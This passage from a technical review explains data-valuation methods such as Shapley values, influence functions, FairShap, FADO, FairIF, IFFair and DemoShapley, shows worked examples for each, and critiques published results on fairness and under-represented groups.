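Nadkarni and colleagues found something similar when they tried to stop OLMo 2 from learning facts, such as the capital of France. In one stretch of training, they replaced the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, like "Paris" and "France", which made up 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. The model still did 31 to 67 percentage points better than a baseline that always gives the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which made up 17% to 44% of the text.

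Changing the overall balance of examples looks more promising. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo further on 60 similar requests, each with many different valid answers. On the original 4,442 requests, none of which were among the 60, deep biases fell from 10.8% to 6.3% and shallow ones from 25.0% to 14.7%. Their experiment was about butterflies and films, though, and didn't measure gaps between social groups.

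Another difficulty is that methods for ranking training examples disagree. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (November 2026) compared 12 methods on seven language models that they had fine-tuned on five datasets. Some methods, including influence functions, use gradients, which determine how an example changes the model's weights in training. Others compare the model's internal states, the texts' meanings, or the words the texts share.

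Rankings based on gradients had almost no correlation with rankings based on similarity of meaning. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher (guessing would be right half the time). Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods were of the same kind. For methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only when one compared words and the other compared meanings.

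Two developers who used different methods to clean the same data would therefore often delete different examples. Schoenegger and Roth didn't study group bias or try to establish which method is right, but they warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data.

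## Valuing training data by its effect on fairness

Data valuation scores training examples by their effect on a model. It divides a chosen measure of the model's quality, called the *utility function*, among the examples. This measure is usually accuracy, but several researchers have proposed using fairness as well or instead. A developer could then give more weight in training to examples that narrow the gap between groups, or delete examples that widen it.

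### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let D be a training set of n examples, and let V(S) be the utility of a model trained on a subset S of them. The simplest valuation is *leave-one-out*, which retrains the model without example i and records the loss:

LOO(i) = V(D) − V(D without i)

Leave-one-out undervalues examples that resemble each other. If two examples teach a model the same thing, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of 0 even if the model needs one of them.

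The Shapley value avoids this by averaging an example's contribution over all the subsets it could join:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|)

The sum is over every subset S of the other examples, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. We get the same result by adding the examples one at a time in every possible order and averaging each example's change over all the orders.

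The formula meets the three conditions that Ghorbani and Zou set for equitable values, known as the axioms of *null element*, *symmetry* and *additivity* (values for separate scores can be added together). A fourth axiom, *efficiency*, fixes the scale by requiring the values to add up to V(D) − V(∅), the utility of the full training set minus that of an empty one.

### The same three examples valued twice

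Suppose a model predicts income from occupation alone. It gives each person the label of the training examples with the same job, and predicts a low income for any job that isn't in the training set. The training set contains two male managers, M1 and M2, and one female nurse, N, all with high incomes.

The test set has ten men and ten women, with four high earners in each group. All four high-earning men are managers. Two of the high-earning women are managers and two are nurses. The twelve low earners have other jobs. The fairness utility is 1 minus the equal opportunity gap, so a higher value is fairer.

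| Training examples | Accuracy | Men's recall | Women's recall | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M1, M2 or both | 90% | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N alone | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| N with M1, M2 or both | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The examples can be added in six orders. For each order, the table shows how much each example changes accuracy, in percentage points.

| Order | Accuracy: M1 | M2 | N | Fairness: M1 | M2 | N |
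|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, N | 30 | 0 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M1, N, M2 | 30 | 0 | 10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| M2, M1, N | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| M2, N, M1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| N, M1, M2 | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| N, M2, M1 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| **Shapley value** | **15** | **15** | **10** | **−0.08** | **−0.08** | **0.17** |

Each manager is worth more than the nurse when the utility is accuracy, but when it is fairness, the nurse is worth most and the managers have negative values. Leave-one-out gives both managers an accuracy value of 0, because either can replace the other.

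A negative value doesn't mean that deleting the example would help. Deleting one manager changes nothing, and deleting both lowers accuracy to 70% and creates a gap of 0.5 in women's favour. By efficiency, the fairness values add up to 0, because neither the full training set nor the empty one produces a classifier with a gap, even though the first classifier is perfect and the second is useless.

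### Computing the values

Three examples have eight subsets, and the number doubles with each added example. Ghorbani and Zou therefore estimate Shapley values by sampling. They put the training examples in a random order, add them one at a time, retrain the model at each step and record the change in performance. Because late additions usually make little difference, they stop once the model performs nearly as well as one trained on everything, and count the remaining changes as 0. They repeat this with new random orders and average the changes for each example.

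Their values helped them find mislabelled examples, which turned up early in all three datasets when they inspected the data from the lowest value up. Leave-one-out did little better than random inspection for two of the three models.

Low values can have other causes. In a test on medical data from 22 British health centres, the patients from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Ghorbani and Zou suggest this was because age, the strongest predictor elsewhere, didn't differ between healthy and diagnosed patients there. The value therefore reflected how unusual the patients were, which is a risk for any small group. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards* (2025) reports that under-represented groups can receive different values.

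### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates the effect of changing an example's weight without retraining. According to *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), the technique dates from 1970s statistics and entered deep learning in 2017. For a metric M, such as the gap in selection rates, the influence of training example i is

I(i) = −∇M · H⁻¹ · gᵢ

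Here gᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss, which describes how the loss changes with each of the model's weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the curvature of the total loss near the trained weights, and ∇M is the gradient of the metric.

If a model has a single weight, with gᵢ = 2 and H = 4, increasing the example's importance by a small amount ε moves the weight by −0.5ε. If the gap grows by 0.3 for each unit of the weight, the influence is 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15, so the example narrows the gap. In a training set of 1,000 examples, deleting it means setting ε to −1/1,000, which should widen the gap by 0.00015.

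The calculation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that the change is small. It approximates leave-one-out, so it gives little information about the effect an example would have in a very different training set.

Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, extend the method from deleting an example to changing it. They estimate how a fairness metric would change if, say, a female loan applicant in the training data had been male. Switching only the recorded sex would leave her other details unchanged, so they train a second model to generate a plausible male counterpart. They compare the gradients of the original and the counterpart. The recommended change was often to replace majority-group examples with minority-group ones. They tested the method on artificial, tabular and image data.

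### FairShap

*Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver, 2023) proposes FairShap, which calculates Shapley values for fairness without training the final model. FairShap starts from Φᵢⱼ, the contribution of training example i to the correct classification of reference example j. The reference set consists of labelled examples held out from the same data or taken from a fairer dataset.

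To calculate Φᵢⱼ quickly, they use the k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which labels a case by a vote among the k most similar training examples. Its Shapley values have an exact shortcut. Sort the N training examples from nearest to farthest from reference example j, and write mᵢ = 1 if example i has the same label as j and 0 otherwise. Then start from the farthest and work inwards:

Φ_N = m_N / N

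Φᵢ = Φᵢ₊₁ + (mᵢ − mᵢ₊₁) / max(k, i)

Suppose k = 1 and there are three training examples. Only the nearest and farthest have the right label. The farthest gets a value of 1/3, the middle one gets 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6, and the nearest gets −1/6 + 1 = 5/6. The values add up to 1 because the classifier gets this case right.

Averaging an example's contributions over the truly positive men in the reference set gives its value for men's recall. Doing the same for women and subtracting gives its value for the equal opportunity gap:

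φᵢ(gap) = φᵢ(recall, advantaged group) − φᵢ(recall, disadvantaged group)

FairShap gives the largest weights to examples that most favour the disadvantaged group, then trains the model on the reweighted data.

This subtraction relies on additivity, so it works only for the signed gap. In the earlier example, the signed gap gives each manager a value of 0.25 and the nurse −0.5. The nurse gets the same credit whether she is added first and creates a gap in women's favour or is added later and closes a gap in men's favour. FairShap's version of equalized odds also averages signed gaps in true and false positive rates, so a gap of 0.2 in one and −0.2 in the other would count as perfect fairness.

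Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver tested FairShap with gradient boosting, a method that combines many small decision trees, and averaged 50 random splits of the data. The table gives accuracy and the equal opportunity gap:

| Weights | Adult, sex | COMPAS, race | German Credit, age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80.3%, 0.451 | 66.3%, 0.184 | 70.4%, 0.224 |
| Shapley values for accuracy | 80.4%, 0.452 | 66.3%, 0.184 | 70.6%, 0.193 |
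| Influence functions | 78.7%, 0.159 | 66.0%, 0.165 | 70.4%, 0.224 |
| One weight per group and label | 79.0%, 0.002 | 64.9%, 0.028 | 68.4%, 0.040 |
| FairShap | 79.0%, 0.002 | 65.0%, 0.027 | 68.5%, 0.024 |

The choice of utility function clearly matters. Values for accuracy left the gap on Adult unchanged, while values for equal opportunity almost removed it.

However, valuing each example separately added very little. A 2012 method that gives the same weight to everyone with the same group and label did just as well on Adult and COMPAS. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Oliver acknowledge that the simpler method is very competitive.

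The near-zero gaps also overstate the improvement in fairness. Some of the averages have margins of error many times their own size, so positive and negative gaps must have cancelled out across the 50 splits. FairShap seems to have removed the consistent advantage of one group, but a single trained model could still have a noticeable gap. On German Credit, a version of F1 designed for unequal classes fell from 0.524 to 0.373, which suggests that the model often gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

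In another test, the researchers deleted the lowest-valued examples instead of reweighting the data. Fairness improved substantially after they removed about 5% of COMPAS or 10% of German Credit. Using influence functions to choose which examples to delete worked well on Adult but poorly on COMPAS and German Credit.

### The role of a fair reference set

In the tabular tests, the reference set had the same biases as the training data. To test the effect of a fairer reference set, the researchers trained an image network to classify faces by sex. The training data was LFWA, a biased set of photographs, and the reference set was FairFace, which is balanced by race, sex and age.

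| Training data | Accuracy | Recall, women | Recall, men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFWA, equal weights | 77.2% | 0.635 | 0.896 | 0.26 |
| LFWA, values for accuracy | 79.3% | 0.742 | 0.839 | 0.09 |
| LFWA, FairShap | 79.9% | 0.782 | 0.813 | 0.03 |
| FairFace itself | 90.9% | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.007 |

This time, using data values based on accuracy removed about two-thirds of the gap, although it had not reduced the gap on Adult. The results differ because the reference set is now balanced, so an example that helps the model classify women also raises the measured accuracy. A developer can therefore make data values fairer by changing which groups the reference set represents, as well as by choosing a fairness metric.

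Part of the improvement came from lower recall for men, which fell from 0.896 to 0.813. The test images also came from FairFace, so the reweighting partly adapted the model to the kind of photograph in the test. Training on FairFace directly worked far better on every measure. FairShap makes most sense for someone whose fair dataset is too small to train on.

### FADO

A fairness value alone can reward examples that make a model useless. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, therefore combine a performance value v_y and a fairness value v_z for each example. Their framework, FADO, has two formulas for the combined utility:

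linear: U = α · v_y + (1 − α) · v_z

multiplicative: U = v_y^α · v_z^(1 − α)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight performance gets. With α at 0.5, an example with values of 0.9 and 0.1 gets a linear utility of 0.5 and a multiplicative utility of 0.3. An example with 0.5 for both gets 0.5 under both formulas, so the multiplicative formula penalises examples that do well on only one measure.

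Both values could be Shapley values, but Pombal and colleagues use entropy, which is much cheaper. They train one model to predict the label and another to predict the sensitive attribute. Ma and colleagues used the same measure to score prompts. For two answers with probabilities p and 1 − p, and with logarithms to base 2, it is

E = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls to 0.47 when p is 0.9. (The paper omits the minus signs, which would make every value zero or negative.)

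The performance value is high when the first model predicts the label with low confidence, because an easy example probably repeats what the model has already learned. The fairness value is high when the second model can't confidently predict which group the person belongs to, because such an example gives little opportunity to link the group with the outcome. This resembles the approach that worked well in Kenfack and colleagues' tests of tabular foundation models.

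FADO's fairness value is a rule of thumb, because entropy doesn't measure an example's effect on any fairness metric. The value also doesn't account for whether the example's own label is correct. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that a high-entropy example may simply be noisy.

They tested FADO on more than 500,000 online applications to open a bank account, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They trained on the first six months of applications and tested on the next two. A model that labels every application honest would be about 99% accurate, so they measured the share of fraud detected when the model wrongly flags 5% of honest applicants. They measured fairness as a ratio between age groups, such as the ratio of their false positive rates, where a false positive can mean that an honest person is refused an account.

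In one method, they gave each application a training weight equal to its utility. In the other, they deleted honest applications from the age group with the lowest fraud rate, starting with those of lowest utility, until the groups' fraud rates matched. They trained 25 models on each version of the data using LightGBM, a fast form of gradient boosting.

The reported gain in fairness is up to 40 percentage points over a baseline, with a loss of less than 1 point in performance. Reweighting generally worked better than deletion, and the best compromises had α near 0.5. Some models detected about 77% of the fraud with a fairness ratio above 0.85.

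But Pombal and colleagues trained 3,300 models on reweighted data and only 25 on the unaltered data. The 3,300 models covered 132 versions of the reweighted data, made by combining 11 settings of α, three utility functions, two ways of calculating entropy and two ways of scaling the weights. The researchers read the best results from the test set, so some of the 40 points may be luck. The paper also covers only one dataset, which other researchers can't access because of the bank's privacy rules.

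### FairIF and IFFair

FairShap needs group labels only in its reference set. Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, achieve the same with influence functions, for developers who can't collect sensitive attributes for all their training data. Their method has two stages:

1. Train the model normally. Then use influence functions to find a small change εᵢ in each training example's weight that should equalise true positive and true negative rates between groups in a validation set.
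2. Retrain the model with the new weights.

The first stage minimises

(G_TP + Σ εᵢ · aᵢ)² + (G_TN + Σ εᵢ · bᵢ)² + λ‖ε‖

where G_TP and G_TN are the current gaps, aᵢ and bᵢ are example i's influences on them, and the last term keeps the weight changes small enough for the approximation to hold.

With logistic regression, a simple classifier, FairIF had these effects:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap | Average odds difference |
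|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8% → 69.0% | 0.303 → 0.265 | 0.302 → 0.170 |
| German Credit | 75.5% → 74.7% | 0.041 → 0.024 | 0.083 → 0.017 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% → 67.5% | 0.220 → 0.218 | 0.183 → 0.156 |

Most of the improvement came from a smaller gap between the groups' true negative rates. The figures for Adult imply that this gap fell from about 0.30 to 0.08, while the model still correctly identified a much larger share of high earners in one group than in the other. Unless the researchers rebalanced the data, the starting accuracy on Adult is also lower than the roughly 76% a model would get by predicting that everyone is a low earner.

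FairIF also worked with image networks. On FairFace, it reduced the equal opportunity gap from 0.061 to 0.011 with almost no loss of accuracy. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the gap fell from 0.498 to 0.315. But the published average odds difference for CelebA, 0.122, is impossible. This metric averages the equal opportunity gap with another gap that can't be negative, so it must be at least half of 0.315, or 0.157.

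On CelebA, FairIF gave the largest weights to blond men, who are rare in the data, and the smallest to blond women, who are common. The weights thus reflected an imbalance between groups, even though FairIF was not given group labels for the training photographs.

*IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses influence functions to estimate how deleting a training example would change each group's total loss. The simpler version of the method reduces the weight of examples whose deletion would help the disadvantaged group and harm the other. A second version, IFFair-Diverse, gives each example its own weight. It can reduce the weight of any example whose deletion would shift the balance towards the disadvantaged group, and it makes the smallest total reduction that reaches a chosen level of fairness while keeping the drop in performance within a limit.

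That second rule can include examples that help both groups. If deleting an example raises the disadvantaged group's loss by 1 and the other group's by 3, the gap narrows even though both groups do worse. The limit on lost performance restricts this but doesn't rule it out.

Yang and colleagues tested IFFair on seven tabular datasets, using four fairness measures. With logistic regression, IFFair-Diverse at least halved the gap in 19 of the 28 combinations of dataset and measure. On average, it reduced the demographic parity difference by 54% and the gap in false positive rates by 82%.

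Its results with a small neural network are more mixed. Here "inverse weighting" means giving rarer combinations of group and label larger weights:

| Method | Adult: accuracy | Parity difference | False positive gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Parity difference | False positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 84.2% | 0.193 | 0.113 | 62.0% | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Inverse weighting | 80.3% | 0.202 | 0.004 | 59.2% | 0.037 | 0.017 |
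| IFFair-Diverse | 84.1% | 0.173 | 0.067 | 61.7% | 0.084 | 0.027 |

Inverse weighting came closer than individual weights to equal false positive rates on both datasets, but it made the model less accurate, whereas individual weights preserved accuracy.

### Obstacles to using these methods on language models

The papers on FairShap, FADO, FairIF and IFFair contain no tests on language models. FairShap was tested with gradient boosting and one image network, FADO with only LightGBM, FairIF with logistic regression and image networks, and IFFair with logistic regression and a small neural network.

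A related method has had a limited test on text. In *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) use influence functions to find training examples that widen a fairness gap, then adjust the trained model, without retraining it, as if those examples had been absent. They applied the method to BERT, a small language model from 2018, in a task based on CivilComments, a set of online comments. They left BERT's weights unchanged and trained only a soft prompt. The demographic parity difference fell from 0.17 to 0.03.

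This result shows that the approach can work on a classifier built from a language model. The method traced bias only to the task's labelled examples, so the result is not evidence that the text used to pretrain BERT can be valued in the same way.

Cost is the most obvious obstacle. FairShap's tests on Adult used 34,189 training examples. Without stopping early, Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method would retrain the model once per example for a single random order. In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, fine-tuning a language model once cost about $8. Even if fine-tuning on smaller training sets cost proportionately less, one order would cost about $140,000, and a good estimate needs many orders.

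FairShap avoids retraining but compares every training example with every reference example. On the Adult dataset, it made about 250 million comparisons in 13 seconds. With the same reference set, the 365 million documents of C4 would require about 2.7 trillion comparisons.

Influence functions are difficult to compute because they use the Hessian, which has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights, far too many to store. Researchers therefore use approximations. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports one that works for models with up to 52 billion weights. IFFair uses a cruder approximation, calculating influence only for the network's last layer.

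Even an estimate that is practical to compute may be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame errors in approximating the Hessian and uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has reached a minimum. They also argue that a change in a model's weights doesn't reliably indicate a change in its behaviour, a problem that a better approximation wouldn't fix.

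Newer evidence is somewhat more favourable. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked three approximations of influence by retraining small GPT-2-style models on controlled selections of text. The high-influence examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. A developer who deleted them to remove a bias could therefore discard text with no visible connection to the bias.

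The values also depend on the validation set used to measure the effect. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses influence functions to detect human feedback that favours long or flattering answers, and detection was more reliable when the validation set was designed for the purpose. The same probably applies to fairness, where a validation set with few people from a minority group would give noisy values for every training example.

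FairShap needs a correct label for each training example, and FADO also needs a known group, but the ordinary web pages used for pretraining have neither. These methods are therefore better suited to fine-tuning on a labelled task. Even there, simply balancing the data by group and label did about as well as FairShap on Adult and COMPAS, and it doesn't require valuing each example.

Testing another set of prompt demonstrations takes only new calls to the model and no retraining, so *DemoShapley* applies Shapley values to demonstrations.

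## An audit of data valuation and under-represented groups

Data valuation is often used to clean a training set by deleting the examples that contribute least to accuracy. *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, a 2025 AIES conference paper by Keziah Naggita and Julienne LaChance, examines how this affects under-represented groups.

They used nine tabular datasets on subjects such as credit, diabetes and software defects, each with 417 to 1,600 training examples. The model was nearly always logistic regression, and none of the tests involved a language model. The audit covers six valuation methods, but most of its results concern three:

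- leave-one-out
- TMC-Shapley, the sampling method of Ghorbani and Zou
- G-Shapley, a faster version that replaces each retraining with a single small update of the model

The datasets were complete, so the researchers deleted 1%, 10% or 30% of the entries in one or two columns, following three patterns. They then dealt with the gaps in twelve ways, such as deleting incomplete rows, filling in the column's average or predicting each missing entry from the rest of the row. This gave 108 versions of every dataset.

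### Values that change with the preprocessing

In a dataset on contraceptive choices, the values depended heavily on how the researchers handled missing entries. They ranked the training examples by TMC-Shapley twice, once after deleting the incomplete columns and once after predicting the missing entries. The Kendall correlation between the rankings was 0.32. This is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders, so about a third of the pairs were in opposite orders.

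The two versions gave the model different information, so some change was to be expected. But on a software dataset, leave-one-out values also changed greatly for examples with no missing entries. On the diabetes data, leave-one-out rankings from different versions were usually negatively correlated. With only 154 test cases, deleting one example often changes few or no predictions, so much of that ranking is probably due to chance.

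Naggita and LaChance call the changes in rank statistically significant, but they tested only whether two rankings are related at all, so a significant result doesn't show that preprocessing changed them. Part of the disagreement may also come from estimating the values by sampling. In *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022) found that two identical training examples can get different estimated values, even though their exact Shapley values would be equal.

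The choice of utility can matter even more. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, ranked examples by their Shapley values for accuracy and then for F1. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on a breast-cancer dataset and −0.47 on a credit dataset, where nearly three-quarters of the pairs of examples swapped order. Banzhaf values, which weight all subsets of the data equally regardless of size, had a correlation of 0.87 on the credit dataset. On another dataset they were less stable than Shapley values, with a correlation of 0.40 compared with 0.67 for Shapley.

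Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, varied details that don't affect the final model, such as whether a very small subset is large enough to train on. Each kind of choice moved 2% to 5% of the examples into or out of the lowest-valued tenth. They also show that someone can search the defensible settings, with little computation, for the one that most favours a chosen group of examples. Their experiments used random groups, but the same search would work for women or for one supplier's data.

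The validation set is another source of instability. When Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation cases in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, the values of the training examples shrank towards zero. They used a nearest-neighbours method from the same family as FairShap's. Their proposed correction uses the values from the noise-free validation set, which someone with noisy data wouldn't have.

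### Why accuracy gives small groups little weight

Suppose one group makes up 5% of a test set of 1,000 people. Overall accuracy is then

0.95 × (accuracy for the majority) + 0.05 × (accuracy for the minority)

The table shows how three training examples might change it, in percentage points, when added to the same training set.

| Example | Majority's accuracy | Minority's accuracy | Overall accuracy |
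|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | 0 | +1.9 |
| B | 0 | +20 | +1.0 |
| C | −1.5 | +20 | −0.4 |

Example B corrects the predictions for ten of the 50 people in the minority, but it contributes only about half as much to overall accuracy as A, which corrects 19 of the 950 in the majority. Example C helps the minority as much as B does, yet its contribution is negative because it causes a few more mistakes in the majority than it corrects in the minority. Shapley values are additive, so an example's value for overall accuracy is 0.95 times its value for the majority's accuracy plus 0.05 times its value for the minority's. The same is true for a language model if the utility is overall accuracy.

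Examples from a small group don't always get low values. If the group is also 5% of the training set, few examples share the credit for its accuracy, and their average value can equal the majority's. The risk of low values is greatest when examples help the small group but make the model worse for everyone else, as C does, or when the group is rarer in the test set than in the training set.

The audit's results were also mixed. In the contraceptive data, TMC-Shapley often gave lower values to women with many children, who are rare in the dataset. Other methods and attributes produced different patterns, and Naggita and LaChance conclude only that data valuation may undervalue under-represented groups.

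### What disappears with the low-valued data

The results for class labels are more consistent. The researchers measured class balance as the size of the smallest class divided by the size of the largest. Deleting the lowest-valued 20% of the examples made the classes less balanced in all nine datasets with G-Shapley and in at least seven with TMC-Shapley. With leave-one-out, this happened in two to eight datasets, depending on the missing entries and how the researchers filled them in. One dataset records whether runs of a climate model succeeded or crashed, and 91.3% succeeded. The crashes had lower Shapley values, so deleting low-valued examples made crashes even rarer.

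Rarity can't explain every case, however. In a dataset of handwritten digits, each digit made up about 10% of the 1,600 training examples. After the researchers deleted the 20% of examples with the lowest G-Shapley values, only about three examples of the digit 5 (0.2% of the remaining data) and 42 of the digit 4 (3.3%) were left, out of roughly 160 each. The model also became less accurate. Perhaps the dataset's six measurements of each digit don't separate 4s and 5s well from the others, so learning to recognise them causes mistakes on other digits.

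The clearest result for demographic groups comes from German Credit, which has roughly 45 women for every 100 men. Deleting the lowest-valued 20% of the data reduced the share of women in all 108 versions of the dataset with both TMC-Shapley and G-Shapley, and in 40 versions with leave-one-out. But neither Shapley method made the age groups less balanced in any version. All the versions describe the same 800 people, so they count as one result that holds across changes in preprocessing, and it may not hold for other datasets.

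### The effect on equalized odds

Removing women from the training data doesn't necessarily make predictions less fair, so the researchers also retrained the model on the remaining 80% of German Credit and checked whether the equalized odds difference had shrunk. The table shows how many of the 108 versions had a smaller difference.

| Groups | Deleted examples | TMC-Shapley | G-Shapley | Leave-one-out |
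|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | lowest-valued 20% | 9 | 6 | 34 |
| Women and men | highest-valued 20% | 10 | 14 | 26 |
| Age groups | lowest-valued 20% | 73 | 4 | 25 |
| Age groups | highest-valued 20% | 1 | 1 | 26 |

The gap shrank in only 18% of the tests overall, which is little evidence that cleaning data by its contribution to accuracy also makes a model fairer. Deleting low-valued examples tended to raise accuracy on this dataset, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement.

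The main exception is TMC-Shapley with age groups, where deleting the lowest-valued examples narrowed the gap in 73 versions. Nine of these are the same table, because deleting the incomplete columns gives the same result however many entries were missing. Without them, the gap still shrank in 64 of 99 versions. More balanced age groups don't explain this, because G-Shapley also didn't make the age groups less balanced, but it narrowed the gap only four times.

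The results are weaker evidence that low values *cause* unfairness. Deleting the highest-valued examples rarely helped either, and the audit has no comparison with deleting 20% at random, so part of the harm may come from having less data. All the tests used the same 200 test cases, of which only about 60 would be women. If the original model had an unusually small gap on those cases by chance, almost any change to the training data would tend to widen it. The published tables give only the direction of each change, so a gap that grew because of one person counts the same as a gap that doubled.

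### Changing what the values measure

The problem comes from using overall accuracy as the utility, so one option is to choose a different utility. Giving each group's accuracy equal weight would change the contribution of example C from −0.4 points to +9.3. A test set with equal numbers from each group, like the balanced reference set in the FairShap test on faces, would have the same effect.

Schoch, Xu and Ji (2022), in *CS-SHAPLEY*, change the utility to protect classes. They start from the problem that two training examples with the same label can raise overall accuracy equally, even though one helps the model recognise its own class and the other makes that harder. The second may well be mislabelled. Their *class-wise Shapley value* uses the utility

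v = a_in · e^(a_out)

where a_in is the number of correct predictions for test cases in the example's own class, divided by the size of the whole test set, and a_out is the same for all other classes. The two add up to overall accuracy.

Suppose a_in is 0.30 and a_out is 0.40, so v is 0.448. Adding one example changes a_in to 0.32 and a_out to 0.39. Adding a different example instead changes them to 0.29 and 0.42. Either example raises accuracy from 70% to 71%, but v rises to 0.473 with the first and falls to 0.441 with the second.

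In the audit, successful and crashed climate-model runs had similar class-wise values, and deleting examples by these values kept the class balance fairly steady. But a class here is an answer, such as good or bad credit, and both classes include women and men. The formula doesn't consider demographic groups, so deleting examples by its values could keep the classes balanced even if most of the deleted examples in each class were women's. Naggita and LaChance warn of this, but their example of uneven class-wise values groups software by a property of the code, so it isn't direct evidence about people.

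Another reply is to use fairness as the utility, as FairShap does. The researchers tested accuracy and three fairness measures as utilities on German Credit and on a dataset of Indian liver patients. On the liver data, deleting the lowest-valued examples narrowed the equalized odds difference between the sexes with accuracy and two of the fairness utilities, and left it about the same with the third. Because the difference also narrowed with accuracy, the improvement can't be credited to the fairness utilities. In all three cases where the difference narrowed, the sexes became less balanced in the data, which is further evidence that representation and equal error rates can move in opposite directions. On German Credit, the results varied with how the researchers filled in the missing entries.

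### Cards for reporting data values

Naggita and LaChance argue against using leave-one-out or Shapley values to decide how much to pay people for their data unless there are safeguards. A buyer who controls the preprocessing could choose steps that lower the price, and people from small groups could be underpaid. Owners would also have to hand over their data before learning what the buyer would pay. Naggita and LaChance suggest that setting prices in advance, independently of any model, would often be fairer.

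For other uses, they propose that anyone who publishes or acts on data values should fill in a short document, the Data Valuation Card or DValCard. It has six parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Introduction | who made the card, when, and which version it is |
| System flowchart | the point at which valuation takes place, such as before or after filling in missing entries |
| Candidate data | where the data came from and how it was prepared |
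| Method | the valuation method, model, utility and evaluation data |
| Report | the range of values, and which examples were kept or removed, broken down by class and protected group where relevant |
| Ethics and recommendations | intended uses, legal and environmental issues, known problems |

The sample card covers the handwritten digits. It records that the 5s had almost disappeared and that accuracy had fallen, and it includes a recommendation against using those values to select training data. A developer who saw only the list of values might have missed both problems.

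The card's weakness is that it describes only one of the many valuations the same data could produce. Diehl and Wilson warn that transparency may not be enough if whoever calculates the values can choose the utility. A card could list every choice accurately and still present the one setting, out of a hundred, that ranks a favoured group highest. Repeating the valuation with other reasonable settings would expose this, but it would be slow. TMC-Shapley took 4 to 12 hours for most versions of these small datasets, and the sample card took about 24 hours.

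## DemoShapley and its claim to choose fairer demonstrations

DemoShapley assigns values to the demonstrations in a prompt, whereas Naggita and LaChance audited values for training data. Xie and colleagues first posted the method in 2024 and published it as an IEEE conference paper in 2025. The values measure each demonstration's contribution to accuracy, but Xie and colleagues claim that choosing high-value demonstrations also makes predictions fairer. They base this claim on one experiment, with GPT-3.5-turbo and the Adult dataset.

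### How the values are calculated

The method needs a demonstration pool and a development set, which is another name for a validation set. It has five steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on the development set with no demonstrations.
2. Draw K demonstrations from the pool and put them in a random order.
3. Add them to the prompt one at a time, measuring accuracy after each addition.
4. Credit each demonstration with the change in accuracy that followed its addition.
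5. Repeat with new draws and orders, and average the changes for each demonstration.

Suppose accuracy is 70% with no demonstrations, 74% after adding B, 73% after then adding D and 76% after then adding A. The changes are +4 points for B, −1 for D and +3 for A. If A comes first in another order and raises accuracy by 6 points, its average change over the two orders is +4.5 points.

DemoShapley uses Ghorbani and Zou's sampling method but prompts the model instead of training it. An exact Shapley value would also require prompts containing almost the whole pool of demonstrations. DemoShapley limits prompts to K demonstrations, which is reasonable because nobody would use the longer ones.

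DemoShapley's threshold for small changes is harder to defend. Ghorbani and Zou's method counts the additions it skips as 0, but the published DemoShapley algorithm leaves changes below the threshold out of the average. If a demonstration raises accuracy by 5 points in one prompt out of ten and does nothing in the other nine, its average contribution is 0.5 points. The algorithm gives it a value of 5, which is higher than the value of a demonstration that adds 3 points every time. The paper doesn't state the threshold, but even a threshold of zero would exclude additions that change nothing.

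Beta-DemoShapley gives more weight to changes early in the prompt, on the grounds that prompts are usually short. It multiplies the change at position j by

w(j) = C(n − 1, j − 1) · n · B(j + β − 1, n − j + α) / B(α, β)

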